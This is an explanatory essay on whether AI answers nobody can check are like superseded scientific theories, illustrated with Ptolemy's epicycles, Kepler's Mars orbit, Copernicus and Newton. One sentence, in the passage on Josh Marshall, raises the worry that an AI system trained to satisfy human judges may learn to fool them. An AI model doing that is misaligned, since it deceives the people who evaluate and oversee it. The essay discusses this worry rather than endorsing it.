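# Is an AI Answer Nobody Can Check Like a Scientific Theory That May Be Wrong? The Argument from Epicycles, Newton and Einstein

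## The argument that AI error is ordinary scientific error

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, diagnose diseases and predict the shapes of molecules, and they are sometimes wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. They sometimes hallucinate. A hallucination is a plausible but false output that a generative model produces itself rather than copying from its data. The person who has to act on an answer often cannot tell whether it is wrong.

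A common response to concerns about AI error is that science has always used theories that may be wrong. Astronomers spent well over a thousand years computing the positions of planets from epicycles, small circles that moved along larger circles around the Earth. Newton's theory of gravitation eventually replaced that model, and Einstein's relativity later replaced Newton's theory. All three were useful. Critics of the comparison answer that scientists found the errors in these theories by testing them part by part, whereas many AI answers come with no parts to test.

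Hardly anyone in this dispute rejects fallibilism, the view that any claim about the world, however well supported, may turn out false. A fallibilist can still accept a theory provisionally, using it while leaving it open to revision or replacement. The disagreement is over whether AI outputs have earned the same treatment.

### The argument in steps

1. Many successful scientific theories turned out to be false, and other theories replaced them.
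2. People who relied on those theories in the meantime were reasonable to do so.
3. The output of an AI system may also turn out to be false.
4. So error in AI outputs is no new kind of problem, and people can reasonably rely on the outputs as they relied on the theories.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but they don't establish step 4. They show only that the possibility of error is not by itself a reason to refuse to rely on something. This is useful because some complaints about AI amount to little more than pointing out that it could be wrong. Step 4 also requires the premise that whatever made it reasonable to rely on the theories is present in the AI case. Nearly all of the disagreement is about that premise.

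Claire Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, comes close to the general form of this argument. She writes that AI models are imperfect like many other scientific models, may always remain so, and perhaps do not need to be perfect. The physicists she interviewed have more specific reasons for confidence. David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow ranks reproducible results above an interpretable model, and Admir Greljo of the University of Basel points out that humans could repeat an AI system's calculations and test its predictions. These reasons supply the missing premise, but only for outputs that somebody can check.

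### Three versions of it

The boldest version of the argument defends hallucination itself. It starts from John Stuart Mill, who held that even a false opinion has value because people see the truth more clearly after it has collided with error, and from Karl Popper, who described science as a series of conjectures and attempted refutations. If knowledge grows through bold wrong guesses, a machine that makes bold guesses could be useful. In biology, for example, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used a neural network to "hallucinate" protein structures unknown in nature, then made the proteins and found that some folded as designed, though many did not.

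But Popper also held that we should keep a conjecture only if it survives tests. Baker's laboratory ran the tests before anybody relied on the results. By contrast, in 2023 a US attorney filed a brief citing six court decisions that a chatbot had made up, leaving the judge to check them. So Mill and Popper give a decent defence of machine output as raw material, but little defence of an answer that someone has to act on untested.

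Josh Marshall, who founded the news site Talking Points Memo, asks whether relativity is true, given that physicists still cannot fully reconcile it with quantum theory. He answers that it is true as long as it keeps predicting what happens. For example, nuclear warheads detonate, and atomic clocks on long space flights slow down by the amount the theory predicts. He applies a similar standard to ChatGPT. Whether it "knows" anything doesn't matter to him, provided it can consistently make claims with evidence that a human will judge to fit the real world.

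That proviso changes the argument a good deal. Marshall would use a chatbot for research, and he writes that a tool that mixes true answers with fantasies is useless to him, even if only a small percentage are fantasies. He wants a citation for each claim. Nobody asks for a citation with each prediction of relativity, apparently because the predictions all follow from the same few equations, so each success lends some support to the next. A chatbot's right answer about one election is much weaker support for its answer about another. Marshall also sees that his remedy could fail, because a system trained to satisfy human judges may simply get better at fooling them.

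The most careful version of this argument is about scientific models and hardly about chatbots. In *AI as statistical methods for imperfect theories*, Gaël Varoquaux (2021) starts from how statisticians usually work: they write down a model of the mechanism, fit it to data, and draw conclusions from the fitted parameters. The parameters can be interpreted this way only if the model is right, and in many fields it isn't, because nobody yet knows what it should include. His later slides, *Revisiting models and uncertainty with AI*, cite a study in which 70 teams of brain-imaging experts analysed the same dataset and reached qualitatively different findings. He proposes judging models more by their predictions on new cases and less by what went into them, since a prediction can succeed or fail whether or not the model behind it is true.

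History supports Varoquaux up to a point. Kepler found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of the long axis of its orbit. He had no modern concept of force and was looking for "harmonies", but Newton needed regularities like this one for his laws to explain. Varoquaux takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt the idea that science uses false models as a means to truer theory. Still, Kepler's rule is much easier to check than a network with millions of fitted numbers, because it is one line long and anyone can try it on each planet. Varoquaux's proposal also demands harder testing, in which a model has to predict well far outside the data that produced it and somebody has to observe the outcomes. Dan Shipper's *Seeing Science Like a Language Model* (2025) offers a more sweeping popular version, in which fields like psychology would stop looking for simple general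 explanations and aim for accurate prediction. That too works only where someone eventually observes whether the predictions came true.

### The reply

The critics grant fallibilism and go after the missing premise.

1. It was reasonable to rely on theories that later proved false because they had checkable structure: people could test their parts separately, and a failure helped show where the error lay.
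2. Many AI outputs have no such structure, or none that their users can get at.
3. So the past use of false theories does not show that it is reasonable to rely on those outputs.

*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a closed gearbox. Hundreds of teams compete to predict how a wheel at one end turns when someone turns a crank at the other. Several top teams merge their machine-learning models into one, which predicts the wheel's motion superbly. But the merged model doesn't show what is inside the box, and two boxes with different gears can turn the wheel in exactly the same way. If a gear wears down, a mechanic with only the model can see that the prediction failed, but would need a diagram of the gears to know where to look.

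Scientists also test theories in situations their authors never had in mind. *Generalizing a Black Box Theory* (2024), a physicist's blog post, gives the example of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles. Physicists take the fields and particles from the theory and use them to work out what atoms, stars and nuclear reactors should be like, and each of these is another chance to find a mistake. People who study a language model mostly just ask it more questions. The post adds that the contrast is not sharp, because some ordinary science resembles the study of language models: researchers who simulate a climate or a young star also run the program under many conditions and look for patterns in the output.

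A defender of AI could dispute the reply's opening premise, which is a claim about history, by saying that people trusted Newton because his predictions were right and that part-by-part testing was a bonus. The reply's conclusion is also modest, since an output without checkable structure might still deserve trust on other grounds, such as a long record of success. However, Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *Could AI slow science?* that accurate prediction can keep researchers attached to a flawed theory for longer.

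### False, unchecked, uncheckable and opaque

People on both sides tend to run together four properties that an output can have separately.

A false output can be easy to check. The polling analyst Nate Silver asked ChatGPT whether a vice president had ever challenged the president they served under in a primary, and it replied that Walter Mondale had challenged Jimmy Carter in 1980. Mondale was Carter's running mate that year, which a reader can confirm in any encyclopedia.

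An AI output that nobody has checked may still be true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that scientists mostly accept these predictions without testing them and use them in later work such as drug discovery. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a high fraction of the predictions that can be compared with data are very accurate, and thinks this record justifies believing the next one. A laboratory could still check any particular structure.

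Fewer AI outputs are uncheckable than people in this debate suggest. One clear example of an uncheckable output is a model's prediction of how much a drug will help one patient. The prediction compares how the patient would do with and without the drug, and the doctor will see only one of those outcomes. Trials can check the average benefit across many patients, but no observation can settle the figure for one patient. The same would be true if the doctor had estimated that figure from experience.

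Opacity is a property of the process that produces an output. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when its users cannot know or follow the steps that matter, but its answer can still be easy to check. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help to secure much of the web. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that the designers derived parts of each curve from an arbitrary starting number, or seed. The seeds apparently came from the National Security Agency. Suppose an AI system proposed a short procedure that had generated them. Researchers could run the procedure and see whether it produces the published seeds, without following what went on inside the network. Duede (2022) makes the general point in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that when scientists can verify an output independently,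 the opacity of its source has no bearing on whether they should believe it.

### What "unverifiable" can mean

Sometimes "nobody can check" means that this user cannot check the answer now. A patient cannot check a diagnosis, for example, though a specialist could. Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that relying on some opaque AI may resemble a layperson's reliance on an expert, and that the same division of labour could guide its use. The comparison is strongest when an expert can check the AI.

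"Nobody can check" can also mean that checking would take too much work. A laboratory could determine any one of the structures AlphaFold has predicted, but no institution is going to determine all 200 million. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) also treats opacity as a practical problem, a trade-off between an output's value and the effort needed to survey the steps behind it in time for a decision, and does not regard it as unique to AI. Researchers can test a few thousand predictions to estimate the error rate for the others, provided the others resemble the sample.

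The strongest meaning is that nobody could check the answer even with unlimited money and time, as with the drug's effect on a single patient. The philosopher Florian Boge and his colleague Paul Grünke similarly ranked the elements of processes, from those that people happen not to know to those that no one can know. But most of the practical worry is about cost and timing, so "unverifiable output" is most useful as a name for an answer that its user, or anyone, cannot check at a feasible cost by the time somebody has to rely on it.

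### A difference of kind, and how to test for one

If checking an AI output only takes more work than checking a theory, or catches fewer errors, the difference is one of degree, and more effort would shrink it. The difference is one of kind if scientists could run some check on a theory that nobody could run on the output, however much effort they made, because there is nothing to examine or nobody can understand what there is.

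Philosophers disagree about whether AI crosses that line. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks it does. On this view, scientists can acceptably depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check because they can hold those colleagues to account, but no one can be held to account in that way for everything an opaque network has learned. *Of opaque oracles* uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample, arguing that scientists can rely on a system if trustworthy researchers have established its reliability by experiment. Mel Andrews observes that optimists and pessimists about machine learning both assume it is fundamentally unlike earlier methods, which is a reason to look at cases before taking a side.

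Four questions make the comparison concrete, and they apply to a theory as much as to a machine's output:

1. Can people detect an error?
2. Can they locate it, in the sense of finding which part is responsible?
3. Can they correct that part and keep the rest?
4. Can they estimate beforehand how large the error is likely to be?

Scientists can detect an error without knowing where it lies. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* notes that astronomers explained an oddity in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet and found Neptune, but the same reasoning about Mercury led them to propose Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

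*Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a recent AI study in Nature Communications that used data on 22 million enzymes to predict what enzymes do from their amino acid sequences. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard happened to read it and found hundreds of errors. Of the supposedly novel results, 135 were already in UniProt, a public protein database. The model had also given the bacterium *E. coli* an enzyme for producing a substance it does not make, and had assigned the same narrow function to 12 different enzymes. So an expert could detect the errors, though apparently only by luck. She could also partly trace their causes, since the results already in UniProt pointed to leaked data and the repeated function to overfitting, where a model follows its training examples too closely. Those are faults in how people built and trained the model, and nobody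 had to read the network's inner workings to find them. Correcting the published record was slow, and her team's rebuttal was rejected several times.

Estimating error beforehand is harder than it looks. A common safeguard is calibration, which requires that of all the cases a model scores at 0.6, about 60% turn out positive. Varoquaux shows why this is too weak. Suppose 1,000 patients get a score of 0.6 and 600 of them have the disease. The score is perfectly calibrated, yet the group may consist of 500 patients who all have the disease and 500 of whom only 100 do. He splits the expected error into three terms:

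$$E[d(S,Y)] = E[d(S,C)] + E[d(C,Q)] + E[d(Q,Y)]$$

Here $S$ is the model's score, $Y$ the actual outcome (1 or 0), $C$ the observed frequency among cases with that score, $Q$ the true probability for the individual case, and $d$ a measure of distance such as the squared difference. The three terms are the calibration error, the "grouping" error from lumping unlike cases together, and the randomness that no model can remove. For the 1,000 patients they are 0, 0.16 and 0.08, so a calibration check misses two thirds of the total error. Researchers can estimate the grouping error only if they have enough outcomes to tell the subgroups apart.

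Small errors may also grow. *Position* (2024), a paper on whether machine learning is good or bad for the natural sciences, finds many safe uses for it but identifies a bias that can grow, possibly enormously, when scientists combine many machine-made estimates in one analysis. Scientific theories can also have errors of unknown size. Before Einstein, nobody could have calculated in general how far off Newton's equations would be, because the calculation requires the theory that replaced them.

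## Epicycles: accurate prediction from a false model

Around AD 150 Ptolemy, an astronomer in Alexandria, wrote the book now called the *Almagest*. It gives a geometrical model for each planet, with a motionless Earth near the centre. Astronomers in the Islamic world and Europe used these models to compute planetary positions until the sixteenth century. The models are false because the Earth moves, but they predicted well. Their lesson about relying on false theories depends on why they predicted well and how astronomers found their errors.

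### Deferent, epicycle and equant

Mars normally drifts eastward against the stars from one night to the next. About every two years it slows down, drifts westward for a couple of months and then turns east again. The westward stretch is retrograde motion, and a planet moving steadily on one circle around the Earth would never show it. Ptolemy's model for Mars has four parts:

1. A point travels eastward around a large circle, the deferent, once every 687 days.
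2. Mars rides on a smaller circle, the epicycle, centred on that moving point. The line from the epicycle's centre to Mars stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun, so it turns once a year. (Strictly, this is the "mean Sun", an imaginary Sun that moves at a constant rate.)
3. The Earth sits a little to one side of the deferent's centre.
4. The equant is a point on the other side of the centre, at the same distance. Seen from the equant, the epicycle's centre moves at a constant angular speed, so it really moves faster on the part of the deferent nearer the Earth.

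*The Ptolemaic universe*, a chapter of Linton's history of mathematical astronomy, gives Ptolemy's dimensions for Mars. If the deferent's radius is 60, the epicycle's is 39.5, and the distance from the Earth to the equant is 12. To see where retrograde motion comes from, ignore the off-centre Earth for a moment. The epicycle's centre covers 360/687, or 0.524, degrees a day, and the line out to Mars turns 360/365.25, or 0.986, degrees a day. On the far side of the epicycle the two motions add up. On the near side they oppose each other, and the apparent speed of Mars in degrees per day is

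$$\frac{60 \times 0.524 - 39.5 \times 0.986}{60 - 39.5} \approx -0.37$$

The minus sign means that Mars moves backwards. Mars reaches the near side when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, which is when astronomers do see retrograde motion.

The model works because we watch Mars from a moving planet. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 10* (2025), part of a blog series on the history of astronomy, explains that the deferent represents Mars's orbit around the Sun and the epicycle represents the yearly motion of the Sun and Earth relative to each other. Ptolemy's numbers contain the proportions of the solar system, though he didn't know it. Dividing the radius of Mars's deferent, 60, by the radius of its epicycle, 39.5, gives 1.52, the correct ratio of the size of Mars's orbit to the Earth's. For Jupiter, whose epicycle has a radius of 11.5, the same division gives 5.2, which is also the correct ratio.

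### Mars and the eight arcminutes

Mars is a hard test of the equant because its orbit is the most off-centre of any planet that is easy to observe. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that Mars follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. It speeds up near the Sun so that the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

To compare the two, put the Sun where Ptolemy had the Earth, since the deferent represents Mars's path around the Sun. Let $M$ be the angle that Mars would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun if it moved at a constant rate, and $\theta$ the angle it has actually covered. The eccentricity $e$ is the distance from the Sun to the centre of the orbit, divided by the orbit's radius (for an ellipse, by half its long axis). For small $e$, Kepler's motion is

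$$\theta \approx M + 2e\sin M + \tfrac{5}{4}e^2\sin 2M$$

and an equant model with "bisected" eccentricity, meaning that the centre lies halfway between the Sun and the equant, gives

$$\theta \approx M + 2e\sin M + e^2\sin 2M$$

The main correction to uniform motion, $2e\sin M$, is the same in both models. For Mars it reaches 10.7 degrees. Half of it arises because Mars really moves faster near the Sun, and the other half because the same speed looks faster from the Sun when Mars is closer. An equant model includes both effects in the right proportion.

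Subtracting one formula from the other leaves $\tfrac{1}{4}e^2\sin 2M$. This is largest at the octants, where $M$ is 45 degrees or an odd multiple of it. With Mars's modern eccentricity of 0.0934 it comes to 0.0022 radians, or 7.5 arcminutes. (An arcminute, written ′, is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30′ wide.)

Kepler found a gap of almost exactly this size. He had the records of Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman whose naked-eye observations were typically good to 2′ or better. *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011) recounts that the circular orbit missed by 8′ at the octants, and that Kepler would not attribute so large an error to so good an observer. *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, a page on the website Kepler's Discovery, reports Kepler's remark that Ptolemy had claimed no better than 10′ for his own observations. The model had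 been wrong by the same amount all along, but the error was too small to detect by Ptolemy's standards and became visible only with better instruments.

### Errors outside the fitted positions

The equant error appeared in the planet's direction, which was what Ptolemy had set out to predict. A geometrical model also predicts things that nobody used to fit it, such as a planet's distance and therefore how large or bright it should look. Several of Ptolemy's worst errors were in these other predictions.

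Ptolemy's model of the Moon gives its position quite well. But to do so, it has to vary the Moon's distance from 64 Earth radii to 34, so the Moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times. According to *The Ptolemaic universe*, its apparent width changes by only about 14%. Anyone could have seen this error without an instrument. Ptolemy may have thought of the model as only a device for computing positions, although in a later book, the *Planetary Hypotheses*, he treated his circles as real.

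In that book Ptolemy also worked out the planets' distances by nesting their zones one outside another. He put Venus between 166 and 1,079 Earth radii away and the Sun at least 1,160 away. His model correctly keeps Venus within about 47 degrees of the Sun in the sky. But at his distances Venus is always nearer to us than the Sun, so the Sun would mostly light the side facing away from us, and Venus would always look less than half lit. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, including nearly full ones, which can happen only if it passes to the far side of the Sun.

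Nobody could make that check for more than 1,400 years, because the phases are too small to see with the naked eye. Galileo's observation ruled out only part of the theory, the placement of Venus's epicycle wholly below the Sun. An epicycle centred on the Sun gives the right phases, and Tycho had already proposed a system of this kind, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun.

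The most instructive example comes from Kepler's work on Mars. Before trying the bisected model, he used observations to test whether Ptolemy had been right to put the centre exactly halfway. His model had four unknowns: the distances from the centre to the Sun and to the equant, the direction of Mars's farthest point from the Sun, and a date when Mars was there. He worked them out from four oppositions, moments when the Earth lies between the Sun and Mars, so that Mars is in the same direction from both. He had no direct way to solve for the unknowns, so he guessed, checked and corrected, by his own account at least seventy times.

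The resulting "vicarious hypothesis" matched all twelve oppositions in his table to within about 2′, which was as accurate as the observations themselves. He had used only four of the oppositions to set the four unknowns, so the other eight were what a modern statistician would call held-out data.

Then Kepler checked distances. The orbit of Mars tilts slightly relative to the Earth's, and at opposition Mars appears farther above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit when it is closer to us, much as a pole looks taller from nearby. From these heights he could calculate how far Mars was from the Sun. According to *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026), the distances implied an eccentricity between 0.080 and 0.099, whereas the vicarious hypothesis needed 0.113. (Kepler's Discovery reports that the distances were off by 14% to 42%, but those percentages compare the eccentricities. The distances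 differed by only a few per cent.)

The algebra shows why he could not have fixed this by adjusting the numbers. Write $e_S$ for the distance from the Sun to the centre and $e_E$ for the distance from the centre to the equant, both as fractions of the radius. The model's motion is then

$$\theta \approx M + (e_S+e_E)\sin M + \tfrac{1}{2}e_S(e_S+e_E)\sin 2M$$

To match the directions given by Kepler's ellipse, $e_S+e_E$ must equal $2e$ and $e_S$ must equal $\tfrac{5}{4}e$, which makes the ratio of $e_S$ to $e_E$ 5 to 3. But the closest and farthest distances are correct only if $e_S$ equals $e$. The table gives the results for Mars, with distances as fractions of the orbit's radius. The true closest distance is 0.91.

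| Circular model | $e_S$ | $e_E$ | Largest error in direction | Closest distance to the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-centre circle, no equant | $2e$ | 0 | 22.5′ | 0.81 |
| Bisected, as in Ptolemy | $e$ | $e$ | 7.5′ | 0.91 |
| 5 to 3, close to Kepler's vicarious hypothesis | $\tfrac{5}{4}e$ | $\tfrac{3}{4}e$ | almost none | 0.88 |

Tycho's assistant Longomontanus had run into the same problem. His Mars model, described in *From Kepler to Ptolemy 24* (2026), fitted the oppositions to 2′ but failed on latitude, the height above or below the plane. In both cases, the model would have kept passing tests of the same kind. The error showed only when somebody tested a different quantity that depended on the same geometry.

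Kepler also knew roughly where the fault was. He had assumed a circular orbit and a fixed equant, and concluded that "of these, one or the other or perhaps both are false". Both turned out to be false. He kept using the vicarious hypothesis to compute directions, because he knew it was good for directions and bad for distances. It was a provisional theory in the best sense, because Kepler knew it was false and knew which of its results to trust.

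In August 1593 Tycho found Mars more than 4 degrees from where Copernicus's tables put it, and more than 5 degrees in the opposite direction from where the Ptolemaic tables put it. Gingerich explains that Kepler traced this error, the largest in Mars's predicted position, to the Earth's orbit in Copernicus's model. Copernicus had the Earth moving at a constant speed on its off-centre circle, which put the circle in slightly the wrong place. Ptolemy's uniformly turning epicycles had the equivalent fault.

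To locate the Earth's orbit, Kepler picked observations 687 days apart, when Mars had returned to the same point but the Earth had not. Each observation gave him a sight line to that point from a different place on the Earth's orbit. Three such places determine a circle, and *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) quotes his plan to use a fourth as a test. He found that the Earth's eccentricity was about half the accepted value. He kept most of the old geometry and replaced one piece at a time. Correcting the eccentricity cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5 degrees to about half a degree, and the ellipse then cut them to about 2 arcminutes.

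### Circles that can fit almost anything

Kepler could have kept circles if he had been willing to use more of them. A point moving steadily around a circle in the plane has the position $ae^{ikt}$, in the notation of complex numbers, where the size of $a$ is the radius, $k$ is the speed and $t$ is the time. Adding an epicycle means adding another term:

$$z(t) = a_1e^{ik_1t} + a_2e^{ik_2t} + \dots + a_ne^{ik_nt}$$

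In *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), Hanson uses a standard theorem about such sums, which mathematicians call Fourier series. For any unbroken, repeating path of finite length, a finite number of circles can trace a path that stays within any chosen margin of error, however small, all the way round. Hanson draws a planet moving in a square. The line wobbles slightly, but with enough circles the wobble becomes smaller than the line's thickness. Circles whose periods have no common multiple can also approximate many paths that never exactly repeat.

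Kepler's orbit is an easy case. For small $e$, the position of Mars relative to the Sun is close to

$$z \approx a\left(e^{iM} + \tfrac{e}{2}e^{2iM} - \tfrac{3e}{2}\right)$$

where $a$ is half the long axis of the ellipse. (The $e$ that carries an exponent is the usual base of natural logarithms, and the others are the eccentricity.) That is one large circle, shifted off-centre, carrying one small circle that turns twice as fast. Copernicus, who disliked the equant, had used small extra circles of this sort to replace it.

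If a method can trace a square as easily as an ellipse, its success in tracing the path of Mars is little evidence of why Mars follows that path. Kepler met this problem when his correspondent David Fabricius told him that a set of circles matched the observations equally well. Kepler did not dispute the fit, but he rejected the circles because he wanted a physical cause for the motion. Gingerich notes that several other ovals would have fitted as well as the ellipse, and that Kepler settled on the ellipse after noticing that the Sun lay at one focus. Kepler's physics was wrong, though Newton later derived the ellipse from a law of force.

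*Teaching and Fourier Series* (2022), a post on the blog Telescoper, says that when two theories predict equally well, the better one takes less chalk to write down. A formula with few adjustable numbers is tidier, and it is also harder to adjust to fit a wrong observation, so its successful predictions are stronger evidence for it.

By this standard Ptolemy did rather well. He used one epicycle for each outer planet and set its size from very few observations. Goddu explains that an opposition alone cannot fix the size of the epicycle, because the line from its centre to the planet then points straight at the Earth. Ptolemy needed a second observation from about halfway between opposition and conjunction (when the planet is behind the Sun). The model then had to predict every other position without any change to its numbers. It could easily have failed but mostly succeeded, which was real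 evidence that the path of every outer planet includes a yearly circular motion. That motion exists, but it is the Earth's, and Ptolemy attributed it to the planets.

### The epicycles that nobody added

According to a popular story, medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system until it became too complex to work with. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* put the number at 40 to 60 per planet by the thirteenth century. Other accounts contrast 80 circles in the old system with 34 in Copernicus's.

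The historian and astronomer Owen Gingerich used a computer to test the story that astronomers kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's model. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), he recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which European astronomers had used since the thirteenth century. The tables rest on Ptolemy's plain model, with one epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of his original numbers. Gingerich then used the tables to generate an almanac of daily planetary positions for three centuries and compared it with those of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful maker of such almanacs in the early 1500s. The positions agreed so closely that Stoeffler must have used the plain model too. If a better version with extra epicycles had existed, Stoeffler would surely have wanted it.

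Gingerich counts 15 circles for Ptolemy and 18 for Copernicus, including only those that determine the longitudes of the Sun or Earth, the Moon and the planets. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 14* (2025) suggests that the figure of 80 may come from a different theory, the system Girolamo Fracastoro published in 1538, which had 79 spheres, all centred on the Earth, and no epicycles.

Recent writing about AI still repeats the story. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* says that Ptolemy's model accumulated corrective epicycles over millennia. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* says that astronomers stayed precise for a thousand years by stacking epicycles, and that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced Ptolemy. That comparison leaves out Kepler, who came between the two and reduced the largest errors for Mars about 150-fold.

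Essays that liken neural networks to epicycles usually do so because a network with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data, just as enough circles can trace almost any path. The comparison is mathematically fair, but medieval astronomers didn't keep adding circles. They used the same few for some 1,400 years, despite errors of several degrees that a careful observer could have found. Gingerich points to an almost complete lack of recorded observations before 1450, so few people had the data to improve on Ptolemy. The history therefore supports a different worry about AI, which is that parts of a model can be open to testing and still go uncorrected for centuries because its users find it good enough and seldom test it.

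### The case that theories were no easier to check

Patel's essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* also contains the best material for arguing that AI answers and scientific theories are in the same position. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI systems on problems whose answers a program can check. It works well for mathematics and code, but the essay argues that it will work much less well for large scientific ideas, because it may be decades or centuries before anyone can check them.

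The main example is Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre in 1543. His system was no simpler than Ptolemy's and, on Patel's account, less accurate. It explained retrograde motion as the result of the Earth overtaking the outer planets, whereas Ptolemy had to build it in, and it implied the right phases for Venus. But Tycho's system implied both too. Copernicus's system also required the stars to shift slightly over the year as the Earth moved. On a strict view of testing, only this shift, called stellar parallax, could rule out Tycho's system. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel first measured it in 1838, long after astronomers had made up their minds.

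Patel concludes that AI systems will be hard to train for conceptual breakthroughs. A defender of AI could argue from the same facts that we shouldn't hold a machine's answer to a higher standard than a scientific theory, because people accepted a theory for centuries before anyone could run the decisive test, and we now think they were sensible to do so.

Gingerich found errors for Mars as large as 5 degrees both before and after Copernicus. *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, published in Inference, disputes the common view that Copernicus was no more accurate than Ptolemy. It uses 301 occasions on which Tycho compared a measured longitude with both sets of predictions. Copernicus was closer in 172 of them and Ptolemy in 122, with 7 ties. Copernicus was closer in 86% of the comparisons for Mars and 81% for Jupiter, while Ptolemy was closer in 74% for the Sun and 63% for Venus. Ptolemy's latitudes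 were more accurate for the outer planets.

These counts overstate the independent evidence, because many of the comparisons come from the same few weeks. Thirteen of Copernicus's wins for Mars are from the second half of 1593, and in August of that year both predictions were mostly off by 4 or 5 degrees. Tycho was also comparing sets of tables, and the Copernican tables used newer numbers as well as a different arrangement of the planets. So Copernicus probably had a modest advantage in the longitudes of the outer planets, but it was too uneven to settle whether the Earth moves, and the defender's argument still holds.

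Copernicus did have another kind of reason for his system, which Gingerich thinks was its unity. In Ptolemy's mathematical models, an astronomer could enlarge or shrink one planet's whole system without changing the others or the predicted directions. In Copernicus's system, all the orbits share one scale because the Earth's orbit affects the apparent motion of every planet. This connection also made errors in his theory easier to detect, since an error in the Earth's orbit spoils the predictions for all the planets. Kepler relied on it to correct that orbit.

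### Checks that are known but out of reach

Tycho tried to carry out a decisive test sooner. In Ptolemy's model, Mars never comes closer to the Earth than the Sun does, whereas in Copernicus's it comes to about half that distance. A nearby object seems to shift against the stars when the observer moves, and the sky's daily rotation has the same effect as moving the observer between evening and morning. Tycho planned to measure Mars's position soon after sunset and again shortly before sunrise, then use the shift to calculate its distance.

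In Gingerich's account, Tycho's attempt in 1582 failed, and in 1585 he got a negative shift, which no distance to Mars could produce. He realised that the air was bending the light from Mars near the horizon and drew up tables to correct for it. In 1587 he found the shift that Copernicus's arrangement required and wrote to several colleagues about his success. But the shift came from errors in his correction table, which he had based on the accepted distance to the Sun, about 20 times too small. He discovered the mistake when he made another table from observations of Jupiter, and he stopped talking about the result. At the real distances, the shift was too small to measure with the naked eye.

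People had also rejected a true idea because they could not detect stellar parallax. When Aristarchus proposed in antiquity that the Earth moves, his critics objected that the stars showed no shift. Their test was right, but their conclusion was wrong because the stars are so far away that the shift is tiny. The shift Bessel measured was about a third of an arcsecond (there are 60 arcseconds in an arcminute). Even Tycho's best measurements were hundreds of times too coarse to detect it.

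Someone who had to decide in 1590 whether the Earth moves got no help from a test that would only become possible in 1838. The test could even do harm if they mistakenly thought they could already run it. The comparison with an uncheckable AI answer holds on this point.

The two cases differ over a longer period. Because astronomers knew what to look for, they knew which instruments to improve and which result would count against a theory. Their attempts could also produce useful data before the test succeeded. Tycho's failed attempt to measure the distance of Mars produced some of the observations Kepler used to find the orbit of the Earth. This kind of progress doesn't happen when nobody can say what observation would show an answer to be wrong.

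Before the Earth's motion could be decisively tested, people relied mostly on astronomical predictions they could check. An astrologer or calendar-maker in 1590 needed to know where Mars would be, and could compare the tables with the sky on a clear night. Hardly anyone had to act on whether the Earth moved, a claim that in 1543 came close to being an unverifiable output. This gives the defender of AI a good example of people accepting a scientific claim long before its decisive test, but a much weaker example of people staking something important on a claim they couldn't test.

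Some AI outputs are easier to check than Copernicus's theory was in 1543, and others are harder. A laboratory can test a predicted protein structure now, but no future instrument will settle whether a prediction of a drug's effect on one patient was correct.

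## Newtonian gravitation and relativity: how errors were found

Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, which he published in the *Principia* in 1687, gave Kepler's ellipses a physical cause. Under this law, any two bodies attract each other with a force

$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Astronomers relied on this law for more than two centuries, and for nearly all of that time they knew of some observation that it didn't seem to fit. George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, finds only one stretch without a widely recognised discrepancy, about thirty years long and beginning in 1788.

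When a prediction from Newton's law fails, the fault may lie in the law, in auxiliary assumptions such as the number and masses of the planets, or in the long calculation behind the prediction. The anomaly alone doesn't show which. Discrepancies in the Moon's orbit turned out to come from a poor calculation, those in Uranus's orbit from a missing planet, and those in Mercury's orbit from a fault in the law itself.

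### What the law connects

A stone dropped near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone is. If the same force holds the Moon in its orbit and weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be $60^2$, or 3,600, times smaller, which is 0.0027 metres per second per second. A body that goes round a circle of radius $r$ in time $T$ accelerates towards the centre at $4\pi^2r/T^2$. For the Moon, $r$ is 384,400 km and $T$ is 27.3 days, and the formula also gives 0.0027. According to Nauenberg (2015), in *The Reception of Newton's Principia*, Newton made a version of this "Moon test" before 1669. He could justify it only later, when he proved that a sphere attracts bodies outside it as if all its mass were at its centre.

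The law also explains the tides. The Moon pulls the near side of the Earth harder than the centre, and the centre harder than the far side, so the oceans bulge on both sides. This difference in pull falls off as the cube of the distance. The Sun pulls the Earth about 180 times as hard as the Moon does, but it is so much farther away that its tides are less than half as strong.

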